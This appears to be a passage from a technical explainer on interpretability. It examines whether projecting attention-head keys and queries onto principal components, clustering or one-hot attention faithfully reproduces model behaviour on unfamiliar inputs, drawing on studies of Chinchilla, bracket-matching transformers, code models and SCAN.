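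$$\frac{e^{3}}{e^{3} + 3e^{-1}} \approx 0.95.$$

Halving the length of the query and of all four keys, without changing any angle, cuts every score to a quarter. The correct label then has a score of 0.75 and the others −0.25, and the attention on the correct label drops to 0.48. A plot that showed only directions would look the same before and after.

Lieberum and colleagues mention two possible explanations for the shorter vectors. The components may mix a general position feature with a feature for particular letters, in which case random letters produce only the position feature. Or the model may have seen lists labelled A, B, C, D far more often in training than lists labelled X, P, B, G, which would make a single position feature weaker for the unusual labels. Their measurements don't distinguish between the two explanations.

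A similar pattern may exist in models that process images as well as text. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) identifies four heads in Qwen2.5-VL that are among the ten most selective for a single option label under every set of labels tested, although how selective they are varies from one set to another.

Lieberum and colleagues wrote the heads' operation as a few lines of pseudocode. The keys become `item_nums`, the query becomes `correct_item_num`, and the values become `token_identities`. The function finds the item number that best matches the query and increases the probability of the corresponding token.

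Lieberum and colleagues called these names correct only "to a first approximation". The name `item_nums` implies that the second item has the same number whether its label is B, X or 2, but the measured vectors differ in length. Even the lengths and angles aren't enough to predict how the head will behave, because attention depends on how each label's score compares with the others. For instance, if all four new keys moved in the same direction, each might still resemble its old cluster while the differences between them shrank. The pseudocode also gives a definite prediction for a list labelled 1, 2, C, D, but Lieberum and colleagues would not rely on it. They think code-like descriptions may be good enough to explain how a circuit works as a whole, but that detailed predictions probably require the vectors themselves.

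The plot was therefore a decent source of a hypothesis, which the altered prompts showed to be about half right. The study's firmest finding is that, for questions labelled A to D, three directions in the keys and queries are enough to reproduce how these heads choose a label. This is a narrower claim than "the head finds the nth item". Lieberum and colleagues limit their conclusions about meaning to the kind of prompts they tested, although they found largely the same heads at work on artificial questions that required no factual knowledge.

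### Position and letter in later models

Chinchilla is not publicly available, so later evidence about the position hypothesis comes from other models. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) swapped hidden states between prompts in three open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In Olmo 7B, when two prompts differed only in the position of the right answer, layer 24 was decisive, and a single head there produced most of the effect. When the position stayed the same but the labels changed from letters to digits, layer 29 mattered. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 may encode the position of the answer and layer 29 the symbol at that position.

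They also found a possible reason why random letters are harder for models. Given labels such as Q, Z, R and X, the Olmo and Qwen models first assigned some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not among the options, then switched abruptly to the right symbols in a late layer. This didn't happen with the digits 1 to 4. Most of the models they tested could match answers to digits on an easy task about colours, so Chinchilla's difficulty with numbered options doesn't seem to be typical.

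Mueller and colleagues use pairs of prompts for a more direct test, which changes the stored position without changing the letters. For example, the first prompt might label its options A to D, with the second option correct, and the other might label them Q, Z, R, X, with the fourth correct. They replace part of the hidden state in the first run with the same part from the second. The model should then answer D, the fourth label in the first prompt, if that part stores position, or X if it stores the answer's letter.

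On grade-school science questions, some directions behaved like a stored position most of the time. The table gives the percentage of swaps that had the predicted result, for the best layer and averaged over layers.

| How they found the directions | Gemma-2 2B, best layer (average) | Llama-3.1 8B, best layer (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to match the position hypothesis | 88 (76) | 84 (74) |
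| Selected from the principal components | 81 (64) | 83 (72) |

These results make it more credible that models compute "nth item". They also suggest that principal components can help find it, at least in Llama. But Mueller and colleagues trained a selection of components to make the swaps work, rather than keeping those with the most variance, so the result supports PCA as a set of directions but not its ranking of them. They also worked with whole hidden states, not the keys and queries of a head. Lieberum and colleagues had preferred SVD to training directions for a hypothesis because trained directions can overfit to that hypothesis, but they recognised that SVD was more likely to miss a subspace that matters.

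Models may differ in whether labels encode position or letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, applied PCA to hidden states at the label tokens, then repeated this with the labels in a different order. The arrangement still mostly followed the order of the options in Llama-3.2-3B but changed substantially in Qwen3-8B. This suggests that position and alphabetical order are entangled in Qwen3-8B, much as they seem to be in Chinchilla.

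Wong and colleagues also trained linear classifiers, called *probes*, to predict the winning option from hidden states. Just after the last option, in the middle layers, probes could identify the winner's position. When the letters were shuffled, probes could not identify the right letter there, but they could closer to the answer. Both models thus seem to choose an option first and then find its letter, which agrees with the division of labour between content gatherers and correct letter heads. However, replacing the early signal just after the last option had a negligible effect on the answer, while the same replacement at the final token had a large one.

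The keys at a label can encode something other than its place in a list. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies a task in which the model classifies a sentence after seeing labelled examples. As in Chinchilla, the label tokens have separate keys and values, and the value encodes the identity of the label. But the key encodes the class of the sentence before the label, which is what the model needs to match in this task. An interpretation of label keys from one kind of prompt may therefore not apply to another, even if the heads look similar.

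PCA plots can also miss information that a network still holds. Wong and colleagues' plots separated right from wrong options mainly in the middle layers, but they could still distinguish them with probes almost to the end of the network. Someone relying on the plots might have concluded that the later layers no longer held this information, when it had probably stopped being one of the directions with the most variance.

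## Testing the simplified model on bracket sequences

Nobody knows exactly how a model like Chinchilla should answer a multiple-choice question, so Lieberum and colleagues could only compare their interpretation with the alternatives they thought of. Friedman and colleagues avoided this problem by training small transformers on tasks with known rules. They could then check an interpretation against the rule and build test inputs that differed from the training data in a particular way. They also did this with program code and command sequences, but their most detailed experiment used balanced brackets.

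### The language and the test sets

A sequence of brackets is balanced if every opening bracket has a closing bracket of the same type and no two pairs cross. For example, `([]{})` is balanced and `([)]` is not. The balanced sequences form a *Dyck language*. The *nesting depth* at a token is the number of brackets still open after it, so in `([]{})` the depth goes 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0.

*Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) notes that these languages are central to formal language theory, where a theorem by Chomsky and Schützenberger connects them to all context-free languages, including the syntax of most programming languages. It adds that a maximum depth of three would be enough to model nested clauses in many European languages. Friedman and colleagues used a much harder setup, with 20 types of bracket and a training depth of up to 10.

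The simplified model has two layers with one attention head each, and 32-dimensional hidden states. It reads a sequence from left to right and predicts the next token. Some tokens are unpredictable. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* describes a sampling rule that makes a sequence equally likely to open another bracket or to close one (or end), so each of the 20 opening brackets has a probability of 1 in 40 wherever it is allowed. But if the next token is a closing bracket, the earlier tokens determine its type. To predict it, the model has to find the most recent bracket still open.

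The test sets are based on the *structure* of each sequence, which is its pattern of opening and closing brackets regardless of type. For example, `([])()` and `[()]{}` have the same structure.

| Test set | Relation to the training data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar structures | The structure occurs in training, but with other bracket types | `[()]{}`, if training included `([])()` |
| Short unseen structures | The structure does not occur in training, and the sequence has at most 32 tokens | `[(){}]()`, if no training sequence has this structure |
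| Long unseen structures | The structure does not occur in training, and the sequence has more than 32 tokens | A sequence of 40 brackets in a new pattern |
| Deeper nesting | The sequence goes beyond the training depth of 10 | Eleven opening brackets, then their eleven closing brackets |

The original model generalised well to unseen structures but was only about 75% accurate on deeper nesting. A faithful simplified model should therefore also make many mistakes on deeper nesting.

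### Matching brackets with two layers

Friedman and colleagues wrote out by hand an algorithm that solves the task in two layers. The first layer computes the depth at each token, and the second finds the latest unmatched bracket at that depth. Suppose the sequence so far is `([]{()`.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | `(` | `[` | `]` | `{` | `(` | `)` |
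| Depth after it | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The depth is now 2. The opening brackets at depth 2 are `[` and `{`, and the later one is `{`, so the next closing bracket must be `}`. Looking for the latest one always works because, if that bracket had already closed, the depth would have dropped to 1 and could only have returned to 2 through another opening bracket, which would then be the latest.

An attention head can compute depth by spreading its attention evenly over all the tokens so far. If the value $v_j$ is 1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one, the head's output at position $i$ is

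$$\frac{1}{i}\sum_{j \le i} v_j = \frac{\text{depth}_i}{i}.$$

In the example, this is (4 − 2)/6, or 1/3. The model also has information about position, and multiplying 1/3 by 6 gives the depth of 2.

Later models of the same language seem to divide the work between layers in much the same way. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer, one-head models with 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10, as well as harder variants. Attention was diffuse in the first layer, but in the second, 98% or more of the attention at a closing bracket went to its matching opening bracket. In the harder variants, blocking attention to that token lowered accuracy on pairs at least ten positions apart by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random token lowered it by about one point.

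They trained a linear probe to predict depth from final-layer hidden states, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth. Removing the probe's direction from the hidden states had almost no effect on accuracy. This may not count against the hand-written algorithm, because if they removed the direction at the final layer too, the second-layer head had already found its bracket and no longer needed the depth.

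A separate test in the second layer's keys and queries gave the opposite result. When Sharma and colleagues removed the directions that corresponded to a probe, attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89, depending on how many they removed. Keeping only those directions also did harm, so they were necessary but not sufficient. The paper reports no comparison with random directions for this test, and the largest removal covered half of the head's 64 dimensions, so some of the damage may not be specific to depth or distance.

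### What the plots suggest

Friedman and colleagues plotted the second layer's keys and queries along their top components. A vector's direction appeared to encode depth, and its length appeared to encode position in the sequence. Another component separated odd depths from even ones.

This fits the algorithm nicely. A dot product depends on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle $\theta_{ij}$ between them:

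$$q_i \cdot k_j = \lVert q_i \rVert \, \lVert k_j \rVert \cos\theta_{ij}.$$

If a query points in the same direction as the keys at its own depth, those keys have the largest cosine with it. If later keys are also longer, the latest key at that depth gets the highest score. The query's length multiplies all of its scores by the same amount, so it can't change which key scores highest, but a longer query concentrates more attention on that key.

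The two parts of this scheme can conflict, because a later key at the wrong depth might be long enough to get a higher score than the correct key. If the ten depths were ten directions in a plane, 20 degrees apart, a key one level off would need to be only about 6% longer than the correct key to do this, since the cosine of 20 degrees is 0.94.

A component for odd and even depths would reduce this problem. Suppose its coordinate is 0.5 for even depths and −0.5 for odd ones. For keys of equal length, the score is then 1.25 at the right depth, 0.69 one level off and 1.02 two levels off. The highest-scoring wrong key is now two levels away, and it would have to be about 23% longer to match the right one. These numbers are invented, but they show how a component that looks minor in the plot could matter a great deal.

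The label "odd or even depth" has the same weakness as "item number" had in Chinchilla. Every bracket changes the depth by exactly one, so the depth is odd after an odd number of brackets and even after an even number. The component might therefore encode odd or even *position*, which the model could obtain from its position vectors without counting brackets. The two match in every balanced sequence, so although changing the prompts helped somewhat with Chinchilla, here a researcher would have to alter the model's internal vectors to tell them apart.

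A plot of the hidden states might not have shown depth. Sharma and colleagues could explain only 8% of the variance in depth from the first ten principal components of the final layer's hidden states, compared with 44% from the full hidden states. Depth is probably easier to find in the keys and queries because the head has to match on it, while the final hidden states mostly need to contain the next token.

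### Two measures of agreement

Friedman and colleagues compared each simplified model with the original at two points. For the attention patterns they used the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two models' attention weights for the same query, and $M$ is the average of $P$ and $Q$, then

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j P_j \log_2 \frac{P_j}{M_j} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j Q_j \log_2 \frac{Q_j}{M_j}.$$

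The divergence is 0 when the patterns are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. The second measure is the share of cases in which the two models make the same final prediction.

The simplified head's attention can diverge from the original's without changing the model's prediction. Suppose the original head gives 0.95 of its attention to the matching bracket and 0.05 to a bracket of another type. If the simplified head gives them 0.60 and 0.40, the divergence is 0.14, but the model will probably still predict the right closing bracket. If it gives them 0.40 and 0.60, the divergence is 0.28 and the prediction will probably change. On harder inputs, where the original's margin is smaller, a smaller shift in attention should be enough to change the prediction.

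### Where the projections and clusters failed

With four components, the simplified model agreed with the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar structures but deviated considerably on unseen ones, which the original handled well. Someone who had chosen four components by testing them on familiar structures would have wrongly concluded that the original model had not learned to match brackets in general.

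On the short unseen structures, Friedman and colleagues found that the simplified head tended to put its misplaced attention at an even distance from the correct bracket. We would expect this if the projection kept the distinction between odd and even depths but blurred finer differences in depth. However, for the reason given above, opening brackets an even number of positions apart always differ in depth by an even number, so we can't tell from this pattern whether the head confused positions or depths.

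They also broke down the errors of a rank-8 projection by depth. The projection matched the original's errors more closely at depths seen in training than at greater depths. Doubling the number of components therefore did not remove the problem, and eight components, a quarter of the head's dimensions, are already too many to plot. Overall accuracy would not show whether the simplified model makes the same mistakes as the original. Two models that are both 75% accurate could agree on every prediction, or on only half of them if their mistakes never overlap.

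The simplified models built from cluster centres were also more faithful on familiar structures than on unseen ones. Some loss of faithfulness is understandable, because sixteen clusters, the number in the paper's plots, would allow fewer than two for each of the ten training depths. Opening brackets at the same depth would therefore often share a cluster. If `[` and `{` in the example above shared one, the head would divide its attention equally between them.

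With more clusters, the simplified head could distinguish more combinations of depth and position. But k-means fits its centres to the training vectors, which leaves no centre for a depth of 11. A key at that depth is therefore replaced with an existing centre, probably one for a shallower depth. A projection is less restrictive, because a new vector can take any position within the remaining components.

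### One-hot attention can look better than the model

The third simplification, *one-hot attention*, replaces the attention pattern with one that gives all of the attention to the token with the highest score. It leaves the keys and queries unchanged and has no components or centres to fit, so it does not depend on a sample of data.

It matches a common way of describing heads. Saying that a head "attends to the latest unmatched bracket" describes a choice of one token, even if the head spreads some of its attention over others. The hand-written algorithm also chooses one token.

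On deeper nesting, one-hot attention slightly outperformed the original model. To see how this can happen, suppose the head gives 0.40 of its attention to the correct bracket, `{`, and 0.35 and 0.25 to two wrong ones, both `[`. The original model gives `[` a total of 0.60, so it may predict `]`. The one-hot version attends only to `{` and predicts `}`, which is correct but doesn't match the original model's behavior.

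The simplified model generalised better than the original here, so someone relying on it would have overestimated the original. For safety purposes, this may be more serious than an underestimate, which further tests will probably correct, because an overestimate might persuade a researcher that no further tests are needed. The difference was small, and the task was one in which a cleaner choice of token usually helps. Still, the result shows that simplification can improve a model's abilities as well as reduce them.

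One-hot attention requires no fitting, unlike components and cluster centres, which can be wrong because of the data used to find them. The discrepancy between the simplified model and the original therefore comes from discarding the smaller attention weights, which the original was still using.

### Short sequences and familiar ones

The comparison between familiar and unseen structures is weak because the near-perfect agreement with four components comes only from short sequences. In a footnote, Friedman and colleagues report that the longest sequence in the familiar-structure set has 30 tokens, which makes the sequences in this set much shorter than those in the training data.

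Random sampling tends to produce this imbalance. Ignoring the depth limit, there are 42 possible structures with ten brackets, 16,796 with twenty and about 9.7 million with thirty. Under the equal-probability rule, each additional bracket roughly halves the chance of drawing a particular structure, so a given structure of ten brackets appears about once in a thousand sequences and one of thirty about once in a billion. New samples will therefore often repeat a short training structure but almost never a long one.

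In an appendix, Friedman and colleagues report that the simplified models gave similar results on fresh samples from the training distribution and on the *long unseen structures*. This is more damaging, because it means the projection was unfaithful even on inputs of the same kind as the 1,000 training sequences that supplied its components.

The projection probably would not have done much better on the training sequences. SVD has little room to overfit a large sample of 32-dimensional vectors, so a new sample should have almost the same components. According to the paper's abstract, simplified models can approximate the original well on the training set but fail elsewhere. For the bracket model, part of the gap may instead be between short and long inputs.

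Sequence length is likely to matter because a longer sequence contains more brackets that the head could confuse. If the norm of a key encodes position, a longer sequence also contains more late keys with large norms at the wrong depth. Sharma and colleagues found that length had a large effect on their depth probe. The probe's correlation with true depth was 0.67 on sequences like those used to fit it, but fell to 0.18 when they fitted it on sequences of up to 64 tokens and tested it on sequences of at least 128. It fell to 0.38 when they fitted it on sequences with a maximum depth of 4 and tested it on sequences with a maximum depth of at least 8.

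All of those lengths and depths were within the models' training range, and the models' accuracy stayed above 99%. The result makes it risky to attribute a loss of faithfulness to new structures when the sequences are also longer. However, a linear probe differs from an SVD projection, and Friedman and colleagues did not fit their components only on short sequences.

The best remaining comparison is between the familiar structures and the short unseen ones, since no sequence in either set is longer than 32 tokens. The misplaced attention at even distances appears in the short unseen set, so very long sequences can't be the cause. But most very short structures probably occur in training, so the unseen ones are likely to be closer to the 32-token limit and may also be deeper. Comparing sequences of exactly the same length and depth would be better.

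Friedman and colleagues' results for one-hot attention are unaffected, because they compare two models on the same deeply nested inputs. The same goes for the finding that the original model handles unseen structures on which the four-component version deviates. Whether the cause is length or novelty, the projection has removed something the original depends on for those structures. The breakdown of rank-8 errors by depth also holds up fairly well, because it compares different depths within the same kind of test. Its remaining problem is that deeper sequences tend to be longer, since reaching depth 11 and closing all the brackets takes at least 22 tokens.

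To separate the two explanations, researchers could take long training sequences and randomly change their bracket types, keeping each pair matched. This would produce familiar structures of any length that occurs in training. If the four-component model agreed with the original model on these sequences, the gap would be due to unfamiliar structures. If it did as badly on them as on the long unseen structures, the cause would be length or something that comes with it, such as depth.

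Either result would also need checking in more than a couple of models. Friedman and colleagues report results for a second random seed, but the same training can produce different mechanisms. One of Sharma and colleagues' models reached similar accuracy with the specialised attention in its first layer instead of its second. A plot of that model's second-layer keys would presumably have been misleading, however many components it kept.

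### A comparison with matched lengths

An experiment on a simpler bracket task avoids the problem with length. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify sequences of one bracket type. The training data fit two rules. A model could accept only sequences whose brackets nested properly, or it could accept any sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The unfamiliar test sequences, such as `())(()`, had equal numbers but did not nest. Familiar and unfamiliar sequences had lengths from the same distribution, averaging 20 brackets, with a maximum of 40.

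Another simplified model replaced every head's attention with equal attention to all earlier tokens. Like one-hot attention, it needs no fitting. Accuracy fell by only 0.6% on average on familiar sequences but changed substantially on unfamiliar ones, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Testing only on familiar sequences would have suggested that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

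Whether making attention uniform helped or hurt a model depended on its heads. Models got worse at rejecting badly nested sequences if they had heads that consistently attended to positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Models whose heads attended to such positions only when the final bracket was at one of them got better. As with one-hot attention, the simplified versions of these models followed the correct rule more reliably than the originals.

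Li and colleagues measured accuracy instead of agreement with the original model, but accuracy can't change much unless the predictions do too. More importantly, they deliberately left the rule ambiguous in training. Such a model can behave in several ways on unfamiliar inputs and still be right on every familiar one, so its behavior on the two kinds of input may be less closely connected than in Friedman and colleagues' models, which had to learn to match brackets.

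The experiment also gives some reason for optimism about reading attention patterns. Both kinds of head were more common in models that later applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar sequences, so the heads' patterns on familiar data helped to predict which rule a model would follow. But the prediction came from comparing many trained models, and it concerned their answers rather than the behavior of individual heads. On unfamiliar sequences, a quarter of the heads in the second group reversed and consistently attended to the positions they were expected to avoid.

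## The same test on program code and on command sequences

Friedman and colleagues used program code to test whether simplified models would also be less faithful on unfamiliar inputs when the models were larger and the task more realistic. Code has brackets to match, but most of its characters depend on a mix of grammar, convention and the names the programmer chose, rather than on a single rule like the one that determines the type of the next closing bracket in a balanced sequence.

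### From Java to other languages

They trained transformers to predict the next character of Java functions. Each model had four layers of four heads, with 64-dimensional keys and queries. The training set contained about 202,000 functions of up to 512 characters, with brackets nested at most three deep. They then projected the keys and queries of one head at a time onto the top components and counted how often the simplified model predicted the same character as the original.

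The main results cover only characters that the original model predicted correctly. Every disagreement is therefore a mistake by the simplified model, so counting disagreements can't show when a simplified model does better than the original, as one-hot attention did on deeply nested brackets.

| Test set | Functions | Average length in characters | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
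| Java, nesting up to three | 7,589 | 240 | Baseline |
| Java, deeper nesting | 2,817 | 356 | No discernible drop |
| JavaScript | 2,317 | 257 | Lower |
| Go | 9,402 | 179 | Lower |
| PHP | 9,338 | 271 | Lower |

Sequence length probably doesn't explain these results, although it complicated the bracket results. The functions in the three new languages average about 228 characters, slightly fewer than the familiar Java functions. The deeper Java functions are by far the longest and show no gap.

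The lack of a gap on more deeply nested Java code is surprising, because deeper nesting caused trouble in the bracket experiment. Friedman and colleagues suggest that in code written by people, other clues in the context help predict the type of a bracket. For example, after a semicolon and a new line with less indentation, the next bracket is nearly always `}`, and a model can predict it without finding the bracket it closes. The average also covers all characters, most of which aren't brackets.

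The paper isn't entirely consistent on this point. One appendix plot covers only closing brackets, and according to its caption, agreement is lower at deeper nesting there too, with a somewhat larger gap after resampling the bracket types and adding new ones. This fits the explanation, since resampling would remove the clues from context, but the paper mentions the variation only in that caption.

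### Copying a name from earlier in the function

Friedman and colleagues also grouped the characters by what the model was predicting, such as whitespace, a Java keyword, a closing bracket, a new word or a word that had appeared earlier in the function. One head stood out on repeated words, where keeping 16 of its 64 components reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on unseen languages.

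The four-component bracket model had looked nearly perfect on familiar structures, so its failure on others was hard to anticipate. Here, by contrast, the projection already changed a quarter of the correct predictions on Java. Anyone who tested this head on repeated words would have known that 16 components were too few, but would still have underestimated the problem in other languages.

The head appears to be an *induction head*, which continues a pattern by finding an earlier occurrence of it and copying what came next. This takes two heads in different layers:

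1. A head in an earlier layer attends from each token to the one before it, and adds information about that previous token to the hidden state.
2. The induction head's query encodes the current token, and its keys encode the token that came before each position. The two match at a position that follows an earlier occurrence of the current token.
3. The induction head attends to that position and copies the token there, which raises its probability as the next token.

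Suppose a function declares `max` and `min`, and the model has just read `ma` for the second time. The key at the earlier `x` encodes a preceding `a`, so the head attends to `x` and copies it. The key at the `n` of `min` encodes a preceding `i`. If a projection removes the difference between `a` and `i`, the head may divide its attention between `x` and `n`.

A real function might contain dozens of `a`s, so the head probably has to match several preceding characters at once. That requires many fine distinctions, which may be why 16 components were not enough. A new language could also need distinctions that rarely mattered in Java. PHP, for example, puts a dollar sign before every variable name.

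The evidence that this is an induction head is limited, consisting mainly of the head's attention patterns on the first 50 characters of two Java functions and its large effect on repeated words. Another head, in the first layer, generally attends to the previous character, as the first step requires, but Friedman and colleagues don't test whether the two heads work together.

Repeating a random sequence would be a more direct test, because the model could then predict the next token only by copying. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a task of this kind. Each prompt contains five random tokens, a target, ten more random tokens and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the target.

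Closing brackets also had a relatively large gap, while whitespace and keywords had smaller ones. Friedman and colleagues think the gap depends on how precisely a head has to attend. To copy a name or match a bracket, the head must attend to a particular earlier position, but the letter after `retur` is almost certainly `n`. High agreement on keywords therefore doesn't show that the projection preserved the head's attention.

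The categories differ somewhat between languages because the keyword list is Java's. For example, `func` in Go and `function` in JavaScript count as new or repeated words. This may explain some of the gap on those words, but it wouldn't explain why one head had such a large effect.

### Three training runs

Friedman and colleagues report that the gap between familiar and unfamiliar code is statistically significant, with $p \le 0.005$ at each number of components. They trained three models from different random starting weights. For each one, they averaged agreement over all the heads, once on familiar Java and once on the pooled unfamiliar sets. A paired t-test then compared the three pairs of averages. If $\bar{d}$ is the mean of the three differences and $s$ their standard deviation,

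$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s/\sqrt{3}}.$$

With only three pairs, a two-sided test needs a $t$ of at least 14.1 to reach $p = 0.005$, so the mean gap must be at least eight times the standard deviation of the gaps. For example, gaps of 3.6, 4.0 and 4.4 percentage points would give $p = 0.003$.

This is good evidence that retraining the same kind of model on the same data would reproduce the gap. It is weak evidence about models of another size or trained on another language. A small $p$ also doesn't mean that the gap is large. Repeating the test with different numbers of components adds limited evidence, because every test uses the same three models.

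### A new verb and longer commands

The third task came from SCAN, a synthetic dataset in which a model translates instructions into commands. Given "turn thrice", it should produce "TURN TURN TURN". Friedman and colleagues tested two kinds of unfamiliar input:

- **A new verb.** In training, "jump" appears only as an isolated word. The test instructions combine it with other words, as in "jump thrice". The original model is about 99% accurate on them.
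- **Longer sequences.** The training examples have at most 26 tokens, and the test examples have up to 40. The original model is only about 60% accurate on these.

They found no discernible gap for the new verb, and a small but consistent one for longer sequences, both with SVD and with clustering.

The result for "jump" is informative because the combinations were new to the model. Friedman and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the vector for "jump" lies close to those for other verbs in models that generalise well on this task. Its keys and queries would then vary in much the same directions as those of "turn" or "walk", and the components already cover those directions. Deeper Java functions may have caused little trouble for a similar reason. An input can look new to a person without producing unusual keys and queries, so researchers should compare the vectors before assuming that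 a projection will fail.

The small gap on longer sequences is harder to interpret because the reported figures are averages over all 24 of the model's heads, which have eight dimensions each. If only one head had lost much of its faithfulness, as the copying head did in the code models, the average would hardly have changed. Friedman and colleagues did not try to determine what the individual heads do.

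### What changes in a larger model

All of these models are tiny by current standards, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. Simplifying several heads together would probably do more damage, since an error in an early head would change the inputs to later ones. Other heads could also compensate for a single simplified head and hide the effect. Bayat Makou and colleagues review evidence that this can happen when researchers disable an important head.

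The same measure could also become less sensitive in a large model. Chinchilla has 5,120 heads, compared with 16 in the code models, so replacing one head's keys and queries will rarely change Chinchilla's final prediction. Near-perfect agreement there would be weak evidence for the simplified head.

No direct replication in a large language model seems to have appeared by October 2026. Lieberum and colleagues came closest when they changed the labels in Chinchilla, because they fitted components on one kind of prompt and tested them on another. More recent studies have mostly tested instead whether a circuit found on one kind of prompt also works on another.

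### Moving circuits between kinds of prompt

A *circuit*, in these studies, is a small set of a model's components and the connections between them. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) looked for circuits in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks, found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts, and tested each circuit on another variant. To test a circuit, they kept the 5% of connections that mattered most and replaced the rest with activations from a different prompt.

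Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one and 7 in neither. In one task, the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. A circuit that Qwen used for the first object recovered 93% of the model's preference for the right answer on prompts about that object, but 27% on prompts about the eighth.

Sequence completion, the standard task for studying induction, transferred both ways in all nine pairs. In the code experiment, by contrast, the apparent induction head had the largest gap on repeated words. Both results could hold because a circuit of this kind keeps the complete keys and queries of its heads, while a projection discards most of their dimensions. The same heads could copy on both kinds of input and still rely on different directions. The new sequences were probably also less unusual than a new programming language.

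Bayat Makou and colleagues found that even differences in connections can be a poor guide to whether the mechanism has changed. They extracted 75 circuits for their copying task from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using tokens of different frequencies. Circuits for different frequencies contained different connections, but so did circuits from repeated runs at the same frequency. Between 85% and 100% of the connections in the induction mechanism were common to all conditions.

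Transfer was still uneven. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer tokens were 92.1% accurate on common ones, but circuits found on common tokens were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The full model was at least 92.9% accurate at every frequency, so the circuits found on common tokens underestimated it, much as the projections did in the bracket and code experiments. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the uneven transfer to the larger size of the circuits found on rare tokens. On a grammar task, where those circuits weren't consistently larger, the circuits found on common tokens transferred better in four of the five models.

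Testing on more varied data is clearly sensible. Friedman and colleagues suggest that also fitting components on unfamiliar inputs might reduce some gaps, but this could hide differences between inputs. Rai and colleagues tried something similar with circuits by mixing prompts from two tasks that rely on different mechanisms. The resulting circuit was about as faithful to each task as a circuit found on that task alone, but it combined parts of both. By analogy, a projection fitted on Java and PHP might work well in both languages while making it harder to see that the head behaves differently in each.

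### The same heads with different directions

The evidence closest to the unseen-language test comes from sentences such as "Ann and Tom met, and Tom gave the keys to", which a language model should complete with "Ann". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behavior in GPT-2 Small to a circuit of 26 attention heads. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that the model reuses the core of this circuit on altered prompts, with a few extra connections, and that the heads keep their functions.

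In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) examined the directions inside such heads. They applied SVD to a head's query-key matrix and split the hidden state into contributions from earlier components along each singular direction. They then removed the most important contributions until the head no longer attended strongly to the chosen token. Across languages, the model used many of the same components, but the directions that caused the attention were often specific to one language.

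We would expect this if the code result extended to larger models. Someone who studied only English sentences might identify the right head but describe it with directions that matter less in another language. The finding isn't conclusive, however, because a projection fitted on English could still retain enough of the other language's directions to reproduce the attention.

### Predicting when a model will fail

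Even if an explanation doesn't transfer completely, it may help predict mistakes. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models, with up to 32 billion parameters, the same sums in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English words, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. The 1% of units most important for digits overlapped little with the 1% most important for words. The two sets shared 14.5% of their combined units in English and about half that in Spanish and Italian.

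These units were in the feed-forward layers, not in attention heads, and the low overlap partly reflects the models' failure to do the sums. The overlap still helped predict whether an answer would be right. When a problem in words barely engaged the units for digits, the answer was almost always wrong. Strong engagement made a right answer more likely but didn't guarantee it.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used directions trained to carry a particular variable, such as whether a price falls within a given range. They took the part of the hidden state along those directions from an unfamiliar prompt, such as one with lira instead of dollars, and inserted it into runs on familiar prompts. If the model then gave the same answer as on the unfamiliar prompt, they predicted that the answer was right.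 Over five tasks, this improved the average score for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones by 13.84% over earlier methods. The method has to run the model on each new prompt, so it can flag a doubtful answer but can't predict in advance what the model will do.

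## Why directions with little variance can decide what a head does

The experiments so far show that a projection can keep most of the variance in a head's keys and queries and still fail on new inputs. A hypothetical two-dimensional head shows how this can happen.

### A head with 96% of its variance in one direction

Suppose, as a made-up example, that every key and every query in this head is one of four equally common vectors: (5, 1), (5, −1), (−5, 1) and (−5, −1). The vectors average to zero, so the first direction holds 25/26 of the variance, or 96%, and most people would be happy to keep only that direction.

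A token with the query (5, 1) gives the key (5, 1) a score of 26 and the key (5, −1) a score of 24. Softmax turns these scores into 88% and 12% of the attention. (To keep the numbers simple, this head doesn't divide its scores by $\sqrt{d_h}$. If it did, the split would be 80% to 20%.) The rank-1 projection turns both keys into (5, 0), so both score 25. The table shows the attention weights for the same query in two contexts, each with two keys.

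| Keys in the context | Full head | First direction only | Second direction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) and (−5, 1) | 100% and 0% | 100% and 0% | 50% and 50% |
| (5, 1) and (5, −1) | 88% and 12% | 50% and 50% | 88% and 12% |

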